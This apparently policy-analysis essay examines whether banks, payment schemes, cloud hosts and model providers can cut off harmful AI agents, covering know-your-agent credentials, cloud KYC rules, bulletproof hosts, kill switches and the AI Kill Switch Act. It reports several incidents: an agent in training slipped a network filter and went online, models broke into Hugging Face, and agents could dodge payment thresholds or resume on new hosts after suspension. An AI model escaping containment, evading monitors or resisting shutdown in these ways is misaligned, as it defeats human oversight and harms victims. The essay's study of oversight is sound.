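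For *Priceless* (2012), Damon McCoy and colleagues followed sellers of medicines and software for about two years while brand owners and the card networks were trying to shut down the sellers' accounts. A brand owner would place a test order, learn from the card payment which bank had received the money, and complain to the card network, which could fine that bank. Banks closed accounts, and several sellers of pirated software went out of business. Sellers of medicines coped better. They moved to new banks, and some began vetting customers to keep out test buyers.

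Several features of card payments helped. A shop needs a merchant account at a bank that belongs to the card network, and few banks wanted to serve spammers. Opening an account took days or weeks, because the bank, the card network and often a payment processor all had to approve it. Banks also held back part of the takings in case customers demanded refunds, so a seller that lost its account might lose money it had already earned. The evidence was also simple. The investigator had a box of counterfeit pills and a card statement with the bank's details on it, whereas an AML officer has to guess from a pattern of payments whether the money came from crime.

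The time it takes to replace a service matters as much as the number of suppliers. If an account survives for u days before the bank closes it, and a replacement takes r days, the seller can take payments for a fraction

u / (u + r)

of the time. Suppose complaints close a merchant account after ten days and a new one takes fifteen. The seller is in business 40 per cent of the time. A web address that also lasts ten days but takes an hour to replace would keep the seller online more than 99 per cent of the time, so complaining about web addresses achieves little.

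### Which agents resemble spammers

An agent that runs a fake online shop would be in the spammers' position, because its victims expect to pay by card and it therefore needs a merchant account. People already set up such shops. After the British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley lost its website in early 2026, fraudsters built copies to catch its customers, and ChatGPT included some of the copies in its answers to shopping questions, according to *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. A test purchase would identify the shop's bank, and the card network could put pressure on that bank without knowing whether a person or an agent ran the shop.

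The agent with the false invoices is more like the launderers. Its victims send bank transfers, which almost any bank in the world can receive, and each account has to stay open only until a few payments arrive. The transfers look like normal business because the victims believe they are paying a supplier. If the agent can open a new account in a day, it can collect money 91 per cent of the time even when banks close each account after ten days. If it keeps spare accounts ready, it never has to stop, and only the cost of opening them limits it.

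A third sort of agent takes nothing from the public. It might spend its owner's money on a server from which it attacks other computers, as OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Neither record gives much reason to think payment controls would stop such an agent, because the payment is an ordinary purchase by a customer who has not yet committed a crime.

### A credential, a principal and a limit

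Banks and card networks are trying to solve the narrower problem of recognising an agent that somebody has authorised. *Know your agent* (Gordon, 2026) quotes Zhuoqun Bian, president of Ant Digital Technologies, as saying that a financial firm has to ask who the agent is, who it belongs to and who authorised it. The industry calls such checks "know your agent". In September 2026 Ant International, a sister company of Bian's firm, began working with Visa and Mastercard on a common framework that would let one firm's systems recognise agents that another had approved.

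The checks rely on digital signatures. An agent signs each request with a private key, which is a secret number. Only someone who has that key can produce the signature, which anyone can check with the matching public key. A register links the public key to a principal whose identity a bank or other firm has verified. The principal also signs a mandate, a file listing what the agent may do, such as pay up to $1,000 a day to twelve named suppliers until the end of March.

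When the agent requests a payment, the payment system checks that the signature is valid, the principal has not withdrawn the credential and the mandate covers the request. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol handles the first of these checks. In a live pilot that Daly describes, the billing company Billtrust uses the protocol to recognise a buyer's agent, and the finance company BILL then completes payment of an approved invoice.

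A test by Kinexys, the blockchain unit of J.P. Morgan's payments business, went further with the mandate. The credit card company Hyundai Card had an agent manage euros in a Frankfurt account and request currency trades when the account needed them. Another agent at Kinexys verified the requester's identity and authority and compared the request with the mandate Hyundai Card had signed. It could then carry out the trade, pass it to a human or refuse it.

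This arrangement works on an agent that punishment can't deter. With a limit of $1,000 a day, an agent that goes wrong on Monday and loses its credential on Wednesday evening can spend at most $3,000. The principal also needs a limit on total spending across agents, because somebody who can register 200 agents at $1,000 each could otherwise lose, or steal, $200,000 a day. A signed mandate also makes it easier to find the person who chose the limits, which supports the ordinary threat of punishment against principals.

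A mandate can protect an honest principal from a dishonest stranger if it is narrow enough. RUSI imagines a small business whose agent settles routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice containing hidden instructions to use new bank details, and the agent follows them. The credential is genuine and the sum is within the limit, so the payment would pass a check of those two things. A mandate that allowed payments only to verified accounts would stop it, but the owner would have to approve every new supplier.

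It is unclear who would bear the loss. British banks must refund payments that the customer did not authorise, but the owner did authorise the agent to pay invoices. Banks must also refund many people whom fraudsters trick into paying, but here the fraudster tricked software. Banks might take more interest in the wording of mandates if they had to pay in such cases.

Know-your-agent checks are much less effective when the principal is the criminal. They establish who authorised a payment but not whether its purpose is lawful. The man with the false invoices could also avoid them by logging in to an ordinary account and letting his agent imitate a person. To prevent that, banks would have to detect and refuse every automated payment without a credential, which would also cut off honest customers whose software has none. The pilots involve large, well-known companies that want to be recognised,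 so the results can't show how well the checks would work against someone trying to evade them.

### Forged names and borrowed ones

A credential is useless if it traces back to an invented principal, so the newer checks have the same weaknesses as know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Those weaknesses were serious before AI made them worse. In 2025 the British regulator fined the online bank Monzo £21 million for failing to gather enough information about its customers, some of whom had given their address as Buckingham Palace.

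*Algorithms of Evasion* (Arnold, 2026), a RUSI study of how North Korea and Iran evade sanctions, found that generative AI can now produce identity documents, bank statements and ship registrations in bulk. AI can also create synthetic identities, which combine stolen personal data with invented details and may include a social media history and fictitious parents. North Korea has placed thousands of its IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies. They have used AI to write applications and disguise their faces in video interviews.

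Forgery on this scale makes accounts cheaper and faster to open. Suppose a bank detects 95 per cent of false applications, so that a forger needs twenty applications on average to open one account. If each application takes a day's work and $200 to prepare, an account takes twenty days and costs $4,000. If software prepares each application for $5, an account costs $100, and the twenty applications may take an afternoon. The bank's checks are as accurate as before, but they no longer cause much of the delay that hurt the spammers.

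AI also removes a kind of evidence investigators depend on. People who run networks of shell companies make mistakes in the paperwork or reuse an address. Registration errors for a ship called the Koti once led UN investigators to smuggling networks they had not known about. Software can fill in the forms for hundreds of companies without these mistakes and give each company a different history.

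Arnold expects agents eventually to run such networks by themselves. When the police arrest a key member of a smuggling ring, finding a replacement may take months, but a copy of a program can take over at once. This part of the study is a forecast, and humans are in charge in its documented cases. FATF has said that there is still too little evidence on AI in this area to support conclusions.

Banks can use AI as well. In an experiment by the Bank for International Settlements, machine learning improved the detection of unfamiliar criminal patterns by 26 per cent. A bank can also check whether a document is plausible, for example whether it lists a shipment of textiles at a weight more typical of machinery. But privacy laws often stop banks from pooling customer data across borders, so each bank trains its software on only a fraction of a criminal network's payments.

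Arnold proposes an automatic circuit breaker. If software moved money through, say, ten countries in ten seconds, the payment system would freeze the chain of transfers until a human had reviewed it. This suits agents better than a report filed within 30 days, because it works in seconds and doesn't need to identify anyone. An agent could learn the threshold by sending small test payments and then stay just below it, as Arnold warns AI systems may do with banks' other filters. Even then, the breaker would slow the agent down and give victims more time to complain.

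The simplest way to pass an identity check is to recruit a real person to help. An American woman helped North Korean workers get jobs at 309 companies in the United States and went to prison for it in 2025. In April 2026 two more Americans were sentenced for a similar scheme that had earned North Korea more than $5 million (Shaheen, Connor and colleagues, 2026, *AI and Cyber-Enabled Tools Are Changing Sanctions Compliance Risks*). No bank could have spotted these helpers from their documents, which were genuine. But the law can deter such helpers, because they have homes, savings and freedom to lose. An agent that depends on them is therefore more exposed to the law than one that can use forged documents.

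### Payment without an account

An agent may not need a bank. In 2025 the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase released x402, which lets software pay for things on the web with stablecoins. An agent requests data or a service from a website. The site replies with a price, the address of a digital wallet and the code 402, which has meant "payment required" since the early days of the web but was rarely used. The agent signs a payment from its own wallet and repeats the request. A company called a facilitator checks the signature and puts the payment on the blockchain, the shared public record of transactions, and the site then provides the data or service.

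The agent pays without giving a name or opening an account, and it can create a new wallet in less than a second. An honest agent could send a know-your-agent credential with the payment, but the payment works without one. A facilitator can check wallets against a sanctions list, but a seller who doesn't want this screening can choose another facilitator or process payments itself.

Most stablecoins are issued by a company that can freeze them. Tether's freeze of $344 million in April 2026 shows that an issuer can immobilise a large sum without a bank's help, but also that it first needs someone to tell it which wallets to freeze. An agent could keep most of its money in ether, a cryptocurrency with no issuer, and convert only the $50 it needs for the day's server bill into stablecoins, so a freeze would take only that amount.

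The traditional checkpoint for cryptocurrency is the exchange where people turn it into dollars, because exchanges must identify their customers. This checkpoint remains useful against human thieves. In early 2025, hackers with links to North Korea stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency, and they had to disguise it before they could spend it on anything the regime needed. An agent that earns stablecoins and buys computing time with them never uses such an exchange.

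### Tornado Cash

Every intermediary discussed so far has been a company, but Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that hide where cryptocurrency came from. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 10 ether, into a pool of many identical deposits and keeps a secret code. Later the user withdraws 10 ether to a new wallet by proving mathematically that they know the code for one of the deposits, without revealing which one. Anybody watching the blockchain can see both payments but can't connect them.

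In August 2022 OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, sanctioned Tornado Cash, making it illegal for Americans to use the service. OFAC said people had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. Six users sued, including some who said they only wanted privacy for lawful payments.

The issue in the case, *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, was whether OFAC had blocked anybody's property. The sanctions statute lets the government block property in which a foreign person or organisation has an interest. In 2020 Tornado Cash's developers had given up their power to alter or remove its central programs. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in New Orleans held that these unchangeable programs were not property, because nobody owned them or could stop others from using them. It added that Congress would have to update the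 statute to cover them. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list in March 2025.

The listing had worked in part while it lasted. Deposits fell by about two-thirds in the first month, according to the analysis company Chainalysis, because the companies and people around the programs obeyed. Websites that had given ordinary users easy access shut down or blocked them, and the issuer of the stablecoin USDC froze coins at the listed addresses. The programs kept running, and anyone with some technical skill could still use them. An agent that can write software could easily have done so, and the threat of a penalty would not have deterred it.

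Prosecutors also charged the developers of Tornado Cash. A Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering in 2024. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, but could not agree on the charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. These cases may discourage others from building similar services, but they came too late to stop Tornado Cash itself, because by then neither man could switch off its central programs, even under a court order.

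That leaves only the people and companies that handle the money before or after it passes through the pool. Exchanges can refuse ether that comes from the pool, because the withdrawal is visible on the blockchain even though the original deposit is hidden. If an agent spent the ether directly on a server, the company renting out the server would have to check where the ether came from itself.

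## Can hosting and computing providers cut off a harmful agent?

A company that rents out servers usually knows less about its customers than a bank does. In 2021, the US Commerce Department asked what information cloud companies collect before opening an account. The replies described no standard practice beyond collecting an email address and a means of payment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). A new email address and a stolen card may therefore be enough to rent a server for an agent. The host can shut that server down at any time, but it first has to notice that something is wrong.

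### What a host sees

The host learns more once the machine is running. It charges by the hour, so it knows how many chips the customer has rented, what type they are, and how heavily they are being used. It also sees where the customer logs in from and which addresses the machine contacts, though encryption hides most of the content of that traffic. Lennart Heim, Tim Fist and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that a provider could use such records to tell whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one. Training is hard to mistake for other work because it keeps thousands of linked chips busy for weeks.

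A host can't tell from any of this what a finished model is being used for. The agent that sends false invoices and an honest bookkeeping agent both contact a mail service over an encrypted connection. A host could often copy and inspect the memory of a customer's machine, but doing so would break its promises to the customer and perhaps privacy law. Some recent chips encrypt their memory so that even the host can't read it. An agent that attacks other computers is easier to spot, because it may try thousands of addresses in a few minutes, and many hosts already watch for that.

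Even a very large host can miss what an important customer is doing. On 6 August 2025, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. *Microsoft's decision to cut cloud access to IDF a double-edged sword* (Albergotti, 2025) recounts that Microsoft investigated after publication and found evidence for the story. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records, such as how much storage the unit was using, and had not read the unit's data. It ended the unit's access to some services on 25 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft blocks Israeli military's access to some cloud services* (2025). The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data elsewhere by then.

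### What happens to a suspended agent

Suspension takes effect at once. The host locks the account and stops the machine, so the agent can't send another email from there. Stopping the machine erases its working memory, but files on the disk survive until the host deletes them, and they may help the police or the victims. The host can rarely stop one program without stopping the whole machine, so a business that keeps its website on the same machine as a misbehaving agent loses the website too.

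The agent may survive a suspension. It consists of a model, a program that gives the model its tasks, notes on its progress, and a set of passwords. The last three may take up only a few megabytes. If the operator or the agent has kept a copy elsewhere, the work can resume on another host from the point where the copy was made. As with the spammers' bank accounts, how much a suspension achieves depends on how long it takes to find a replacement host.

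### Know your customer comes to the cloud

On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to write rules that would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them and moving to new ones before investigators caught up. Some rented through foreign resellers that might keep no record of their customers' identities.

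*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, an October 2023 paper by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, proposed that companies that rent out large amounts of computing power identify their customers, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. A threshold, which the government would keep adjusting, would exempt everyone except developers of the most advanced AI models. Egan and Heim pointed out that renting out chips is easier to control than selling them, because a cloud company can suspend access at any time but nobody can recall a chip once it has left the country.

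Later that month, in his executive order on AI, President Biden told the department to require reports on foreign customers who train large models. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule that combined the two orders. Its customer identification programme would have covered foreign customers of "infrastructure as a service", rented machines on which customers install their own software. Cloud companies would have had to collect each customer's name, address, contact details and source of payment, and the internet addresses used to manage the account. They would also have had to make sure that foreign resellers verified their own customers. The department could also have barred or restricted accounts for foreigners with a record of using American servers for attacks, or for customers in a country where many people did so.

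The reporting duty was much narrower. A cloud company would have had to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large model that could assist malicious hacking. Biden's order set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, more than had been used to train almost any model at the time.

Under this rule, the foreign operator of the invoice agent would have had to identify himself even to rent the cheapest server, but an American running the same agent would not. Neither would have prompted a report, because the reporting requirement covers training a model, not running a finished one.

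The rule never took effect. Trump removed the basis for the training reports when he revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but his own 2021 order remained. After that, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal. In December 2026 Microsoft was still asking the government to make such checks compulsory.

### Renting what China cannot buy

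Congress has since concentrated on China. American export controls stop Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, but do not clearly stop them from renting the same chips in data centres elsewhere. According to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the Commerce Department has held since 2009 that its powers don't extend to cloud services. Chinese companies reportedly rent enough chips to raise China's supply of advanced computing power by at least 60 per cent in 2026.

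The Remote Access Security Act would give the department that power. The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate had not voted on it by April. IAPS was still urging the committee to amend the Senate's version after the June order against Anthropic's models.

The House version appears to cover finished software used over the internet, including AI models. The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) covers only rented machines, and only when the customer is a government, company or person connected to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. It also requires the Commerce Secretary to find a serious risk. One example it gives of such a risk is training a model that "evades human control or oversight" by deception, so the senators evidently had uncontrollable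 AI in mind. But the bill would not cover an agent of that kind if its owner had no connection to those four countries, or if it had no owner.

The department issued a rule without waiting for the Senate. Since 19 November 2026, it has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China and other countries under an American arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule avoids the problem of legal authority by controlling the chips and how people use them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to avoid the existing restrictions. That is a sensible aim for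 export policy, but the rule selects customers by where they are headquartered and has little to do with what they run.

American law generally bars cloud companies from giving customers' records to the government unasked, so a host that reports a customer it suspects takes a legal risk. Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let companies report suspected misuse by customers associated with American adversaries. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar announced it in June 2026. The Office of Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026) describes these reports as voluntary, but it also quotes Moolenaar as saying the bill would require companies to verify who their users are. An earlier draft, which Gottheimer had prepared for the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in January, did contain that requirement. The official title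 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* mentions only "exceptions for notifications", which fits a bill that only permits voluntary reports.

A host that reports a customer voluntarily uses staff time, may lose the customer, and earns no money from the report. Some hosts will report anyway, out of concern for their reputation or for national security. The exception would be more useful against agents if it covered any customer, of any nationality, whom a host had good reason to suspect of a serious crime.

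### Two views of identity checks

Microsoft has asked for compulsory checks since 2023. That year it proposed that the government license the most powerful models and the data centres that run them, and that AI companies "know one's cloud, one's customers, and one's content", as Fortune (2023) reported. Its president, Brad Smith, was due to call again on 8 December 2026 for the government to make cloud companies screen customers who develop AI on their machines and report suspicious behaviour, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026). Smith argued that this would add a layer of protection for open-weight models. He has a point, because a host can still refuse to run such a model after its developer has lost control of it.

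Microsoft is less keen on checking every customer. In its comments on the 2024 proposal, it objected to "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" and asked the department to collect only the most useful data (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*). Microsoft can afford a compliance department more easily than its small competitors can, so compulsory screening would cost them more.

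The US Chamber of Commerce, whose members include global cloud companies, wanted the department to drop the identity checks. Voci (2024), who wrote its comments, argued that the checks depend on criminals telling the truth about themselves. Hackers working for foreign governments often steal an American customer's login details, and a check would then confirm the victim's identity. They also use prepaid cards and abandon a server as soon as anyone notices it. In 2023 intruders took an average of 62 minutes to spread from the first computer they broke into, and the fastest took two minutes, so investigators would usually read the customer's file only after the damage was done.

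The Chamber preferred abuse-prevention programmes, in which a host looks for signs of an attack and acts on them, whoever the customer is. It added that hosts, unlike banks, have no international standards for identity checks, and that most foreign hosts don't check customers' identities at all. Fortune (2024) reported a similar worry among American cloud companies, which feared losing business to foreign rivals if allied countries did not adopt comparable rules.

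The Chamber is probably right that identity checks would catch few skilled hackers by themselves. But they lengthen the time an agent needs to find another machine after its host stops it, while abuse prevention shortens the time it runs before then. The two times combine as they did for the spammers' merchant accounts. Suppose the agent now runs for ten days before anyone stops it and takes an hour to find another machine.

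| | Replacement takes one hour | Replacement takes five days |
|---|---|---|
| Host stops the agent after ten days | active 99.6% of the time | active 67% of the time |
| Host stops the agent after one day | active 96% of the time | active 17% of the time |

Better monitoring alone hardly affects the agent, because it returns within an hour. Identity checks alone do more but still leave it active two-thirds of the time. With both, it is idle five days out of six. These figures assume that every host makes the checks and that the agent keeps no spare machine. Both assumptions could fail if the agent has stolen logins.

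The 2024 proposal would have exempted a cloud company from identity checks if it had a good enough programme for deterring abuse. That would save money, but it would remove the part of the defence that slows down an agent able to move in an hour.

### How much hardware an agent needs

An agent that calls a commercial model over the internet needs only a small server for the program that directs it, which costs perhaps $5 a month. An agent that runs its own copy of an open-weight model needs enough memory to hold the model's weights, also called parameters. If there are N parameters and each takes b bits, the memory in bytes is

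M = N × b / 8

Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, has about a trillion parameters and stores most of them in 4 bits each. Storing all of them that way would take about 500 gigabytes, but some parts of the model use more bits, so the files total about 600 gigabytes.

Five of Nvidia's H200s, advanced AI chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, would hold the model. Hosts usually rent them in machines of eight, whose combined 1,128 gigabytes leave ample room for the text the agent is working on. Rental prices vary, but at $3 per chip an hour the machine costs $24 an hour, or about $17,500 a month, which one paid invoice for $20,000 would cover. Newer open-weight models may be larger, but a model twice the size would need only about twice the hardware.

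Smaller models cost much less to run. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, has 117 billion parameters and fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, which costs $72 a day at the same rate. The model also runs, more slowly, on a desktop computer that Nvidia launched in 2025 for about $4,000, and someone who runs it on such a computer at home has no hosting provider that could cut them off.

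Training a large model takes far more computing power than running one. If a chip of this type performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a developer would need about 32,000 chips for three months, at a cost of roughly $200 million, to reach the 10²⁶ operations in Biden's order. The eight chips that run Kimi K2.5 would take almost a thousand years. A reporting rule designed for such projects would not detect an agent, and a threshold low enough to cover eight chips would also cover ordinary companies that run their own models.

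There are also many hosts with suitable chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, counted 209 companies in the market for rented AI chips in late 2025. If each independently had a 99 per cent chance of refusing a harmful agent, an agent that tried them all would still have an 88 per cent chance of finding a machine.

An agent can move to a new machine quickly. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, the machine can download the 600 gigabytes of Kimi K2.5 from a public website in about eight minutes, so the agent does not need to save its old copy. Opening an account and obtaining the chips takes longer, and identity checks would add to the delay.

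### Hosts that ignore complaints

Some hosts would never cooperate. Criminals call them "bulletproof" because they ignore complaints and warn customers about police investigations. Requiring identity checks is pointless when a host sells anonymity, so governments have tried to disable the hosts themselves.

In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on Zservers, a Russian host that had rented servers to users of LockBit, a program that locks victims' files until they pay a ransom. The same week Dutch police took 127 of its servers offline in Amsterdam. The police could do this because Zservers had put the machines in a Dutch data centre, within reach of a Dutch court. LockBit's developers outlasted the host and released a new version of the program that September.

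The United States imposed sanctions on Aeza, another Russian host, on 1 July 2025. Its customers had included sellers of password-stealing software. About three weeks later, the security company Silent Push saw Aeza begin to move its internet addresses to the network of Hypercore, a company registered in Britain. The Treasury added Hypercore to the sanctions list on 19 November, so using another company's name had let Aeza avoid the sanctions for about four months. News of the European Union's plan to sanction another host, Stark Industries, leaked before the listing in May 2025. According to the security company Recorded Future, Stark began to reorganise before it was listed and soon reappeared under another brand.

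Sanctions against a host are supposed to work through its suppliers of network connections, data-centre space and payment services. Cutting off a host in this way can be very effective when a lot of crime depends on it. In November 2008 two network companies disconnected McColo, a Californian host from which spammers controlled hundreds of thousands of hijacked computers. Spam worldwide fell by roughly two-thirds almost at once, and took months to recover. The disconnection had such a large effect because the spammers had put most of their controls in one place. Agents that each run on their own rented machine would not offer a single target like this.

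The best measurements of how fast an illegal service recovers concern "booters", websites that flood a victim's computer with traffic for a fee. In *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), Anh Vu, Ben Collier and colleagues studied two rounds of police seizures that began in December 2022. More than half of the websites seized in the first round came back under new names, typically within a day, and all of those seized in the second came back, typically within two days. The first round cut attacks worldwide by 20 to 40 per cent, but for six weeks at most, and the second round had little effect.

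The seizures did drive away the booters' customers. The sites that returned had lost 80 to 90 per cent of their visitors, because customers did not know the new address or no longer trusted it, and some operators gave up. An agent that sells something to the public would suffer in the same way, but one that sends false invoices or breaks into databases has no customers to lose by moving to another server.

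An agent that runs its own model would probably find bulletproof hosts less useful than a spammer does. A machine with eight H200s costs several hundred thousand dollars, and a host that expects the police to seize its equipment has good reason not to buy one. The agent would more likely have to rent from a lawful host, steal a lawful customer's login, or use a smaller model. Bulletproof hosts do have plenty of $5 servers. An agent that runs on one doesn't need a US cloud company to host it, but it still has to send each request to whoever runs its model.

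## Can model providers cut off a harmful agent?

The model provider looks best placed of all an agent's suppliers to stop it. The program on the $5 server holds the agent's notes and passwords, but at every step it has to send a description of the situation to the provider's model, which returns an action such as sending an email or opening a web page. If the provider refuses the next request, the agent stops mid-task. Copying the program to another host doesn't help, because the model still runs on the provider's machines.

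The model provider can also see more than the other service providers, because it has to decrypt incoming requests before the model can process them. In the false-invoice case, the man's bank sees a transfer and his hosting company sees encrypted traffic, but his model provider has the text of the email and the instruction to replace the supplier's account number with his own.

Stopping the model does not undo what the agent has already done. A script it has planted on somebody's computer can keep running without any model.

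### From the sign-up page to the ban

A provider can check customers before serving them, watch how they use the model and close the accounts of those who break its rules. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes how the company closed accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian propaganda campaign in October 2026. The Russian operators had set up a sham research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents. The Iranian operators had placed nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists.

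The initial checks had not kept either group out. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, but the Russian operators connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. The Iranians used VPNs too. Monitoring did find both groups, though perhaps late. The earliest Iranian article that OpenAI identified appeared in July 2025, so if the operators used ChatGPT from the beginning, they had access for about fifteen months before OpenAI banned them.

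It is hard to know how much the bans achieved. Employees in Latin America, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, wrote much of the centre's published research without AI. OpenAI thought that both campaigns closely resembled those from before AI. *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the company had also banned Russian accounts in August over covert propaganda.

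In the October cases, people ran the campaigns and used the chatbot as a tool. A ban would be far more disruptive to an agent that relies on the model for every decision, but perhaps only briefly. The agent's notes are on the operator's server, and the operator may only have to change a few settings to send them to another provider's model.

Harmful use is hard to spot because each request may look innocent. A request for a polite invoice is ordinary, so a provider that checks requests one at a time could miss two hundred invoices in the names of two hundred suppliers, all with the same new bank account. OpenAI met a version of this problem when its staff tried out a model built for long tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had missed, so the company paused access. It added monitoring of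 the model's whole course of action before restoring access to a limited group.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that such monitoring requires about 20 per cent more computing power during development. Monitors can also read a model's written reasoning, but Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that this reasoning does not always accurately reflect the model's motives (The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*).

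### Thirty-five seconds

A provider may also need to halt a model that no customer is using. OpenAI was slow to do so on 20 September 2026, when an agent in a training environment found a gap in the network filter and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and employees shut it down manually roughly two and a half hours after the alert (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*).

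OpenAI already had a rule for this kind of case. According to TechSpot, controls the company had announced in August required staff to pause an activity if they could not rule out a breach within 30 minutes. That rule was evidently not enough without a working switch.

OpenAI has since built a central system that, according to its *Control Room*, halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works. A monitoring model checks what the model in training is doing and, if it finds a serious problem, sends the job's identification number to Control Room. Each job needs permission whenever it asks a model for more output, and the next request from a halted job fails. There is a delay because the system stores recent permissions for a short time. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers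 with it, every job connected to it loses permission until it works again. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the wider safeguards, under which frontier training now runs without live internet access.

If Control Room had acted on the September alert, the agent would have been online for less than 13 minutes instead of about 162. Twelve of those minutes came before the alert, so OpenAI would now gain more from detecting trouble sooner than from cutting agents off faster.

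The 35-second figure applies to research jobs. OpenAI serves its customers through a more centralised system with separate procedures for taking a model offline, so we can't infer from that figure how quickly it could stop a customer's agent. Stan cites experts who doubt that any switch is enough, because large models run in data centres around the world and a company may not control all of them. But Anthropic withdrew Fable and Mythos from every customer within hours in June, so a provider can apparently shut down a commercial model if it wants to.

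### The AI Kill Switch Act

Federal law does not yet require a provider to have such a switch. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to change that on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is narrower than its name suggests.

It covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at American cloud prices. A company has duties only if it operates such a system, or a product containing one, and offers the technology to others through a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, would update these definitions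 every year.

A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, end users' access, suspend a particular account and shut the whole system down. It would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. There are four kinds:

- the model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- the model hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system
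- the model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

The last kind has no minimum level of harm, so it could cover trivial events as well as disasters. But nothing counts if it happens during structured testing, such as red-teaming, where testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

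Once DHS determines that a covered incident has occurred, it may order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. It must first consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, tell users about the order as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied. DHS would then check the company's compliance and report to Congress.

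The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. DHS would have five days to answer, and a failure to answer would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue. The bill gives customers no appeal, so a business that lost its bookkeeping agent would have to hope that the provider objected.

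Under the bill, fines could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year, for defying an order. If the fine were the only threat, a company could still profit by keeping a model online that earned more than that after running costs. The bill's effect on the biggest companies therefore depends on another clause, which lets the Attorney General ask a court to intervene. The bill also forgives a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it.

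The bill would probably not have let DHS issue an order over the break-in that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the incident began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The bill excludes red-teaming, which it defines as testing in a controlled environment. A government lawyer could argue that this exclusion does not apply because OpenAI had lost control of its environment once the models reached another company's database. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it does not define. Congress could resolve this by excluding only incidents that stay inside the test.

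The agent with the false invoices would probably not trigger an order either, because it pursues the goal its operator gave it and steals far less than $100 million. DHS could act only if the agent also hid its conduct from the provider's monitors, or if a court decided that a goal the developer never intended was enough. The provider would need the ability to suspend the man's account, because the bill mentions accounts that pose a risk of breaking the law, but the bill does not plainly say that the provider must use that ability. DHS may also identify such accounts itself, and a company might close any account DHS names without waiting for an order, because it fears the department.

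The order against Fable would have failed under this bill because nobody had reported an actual incident, only a way to get past the safeguards. But the bill does not change the Commerce Department's export powers, so a government that could not meet the bill's test could still use those powers.

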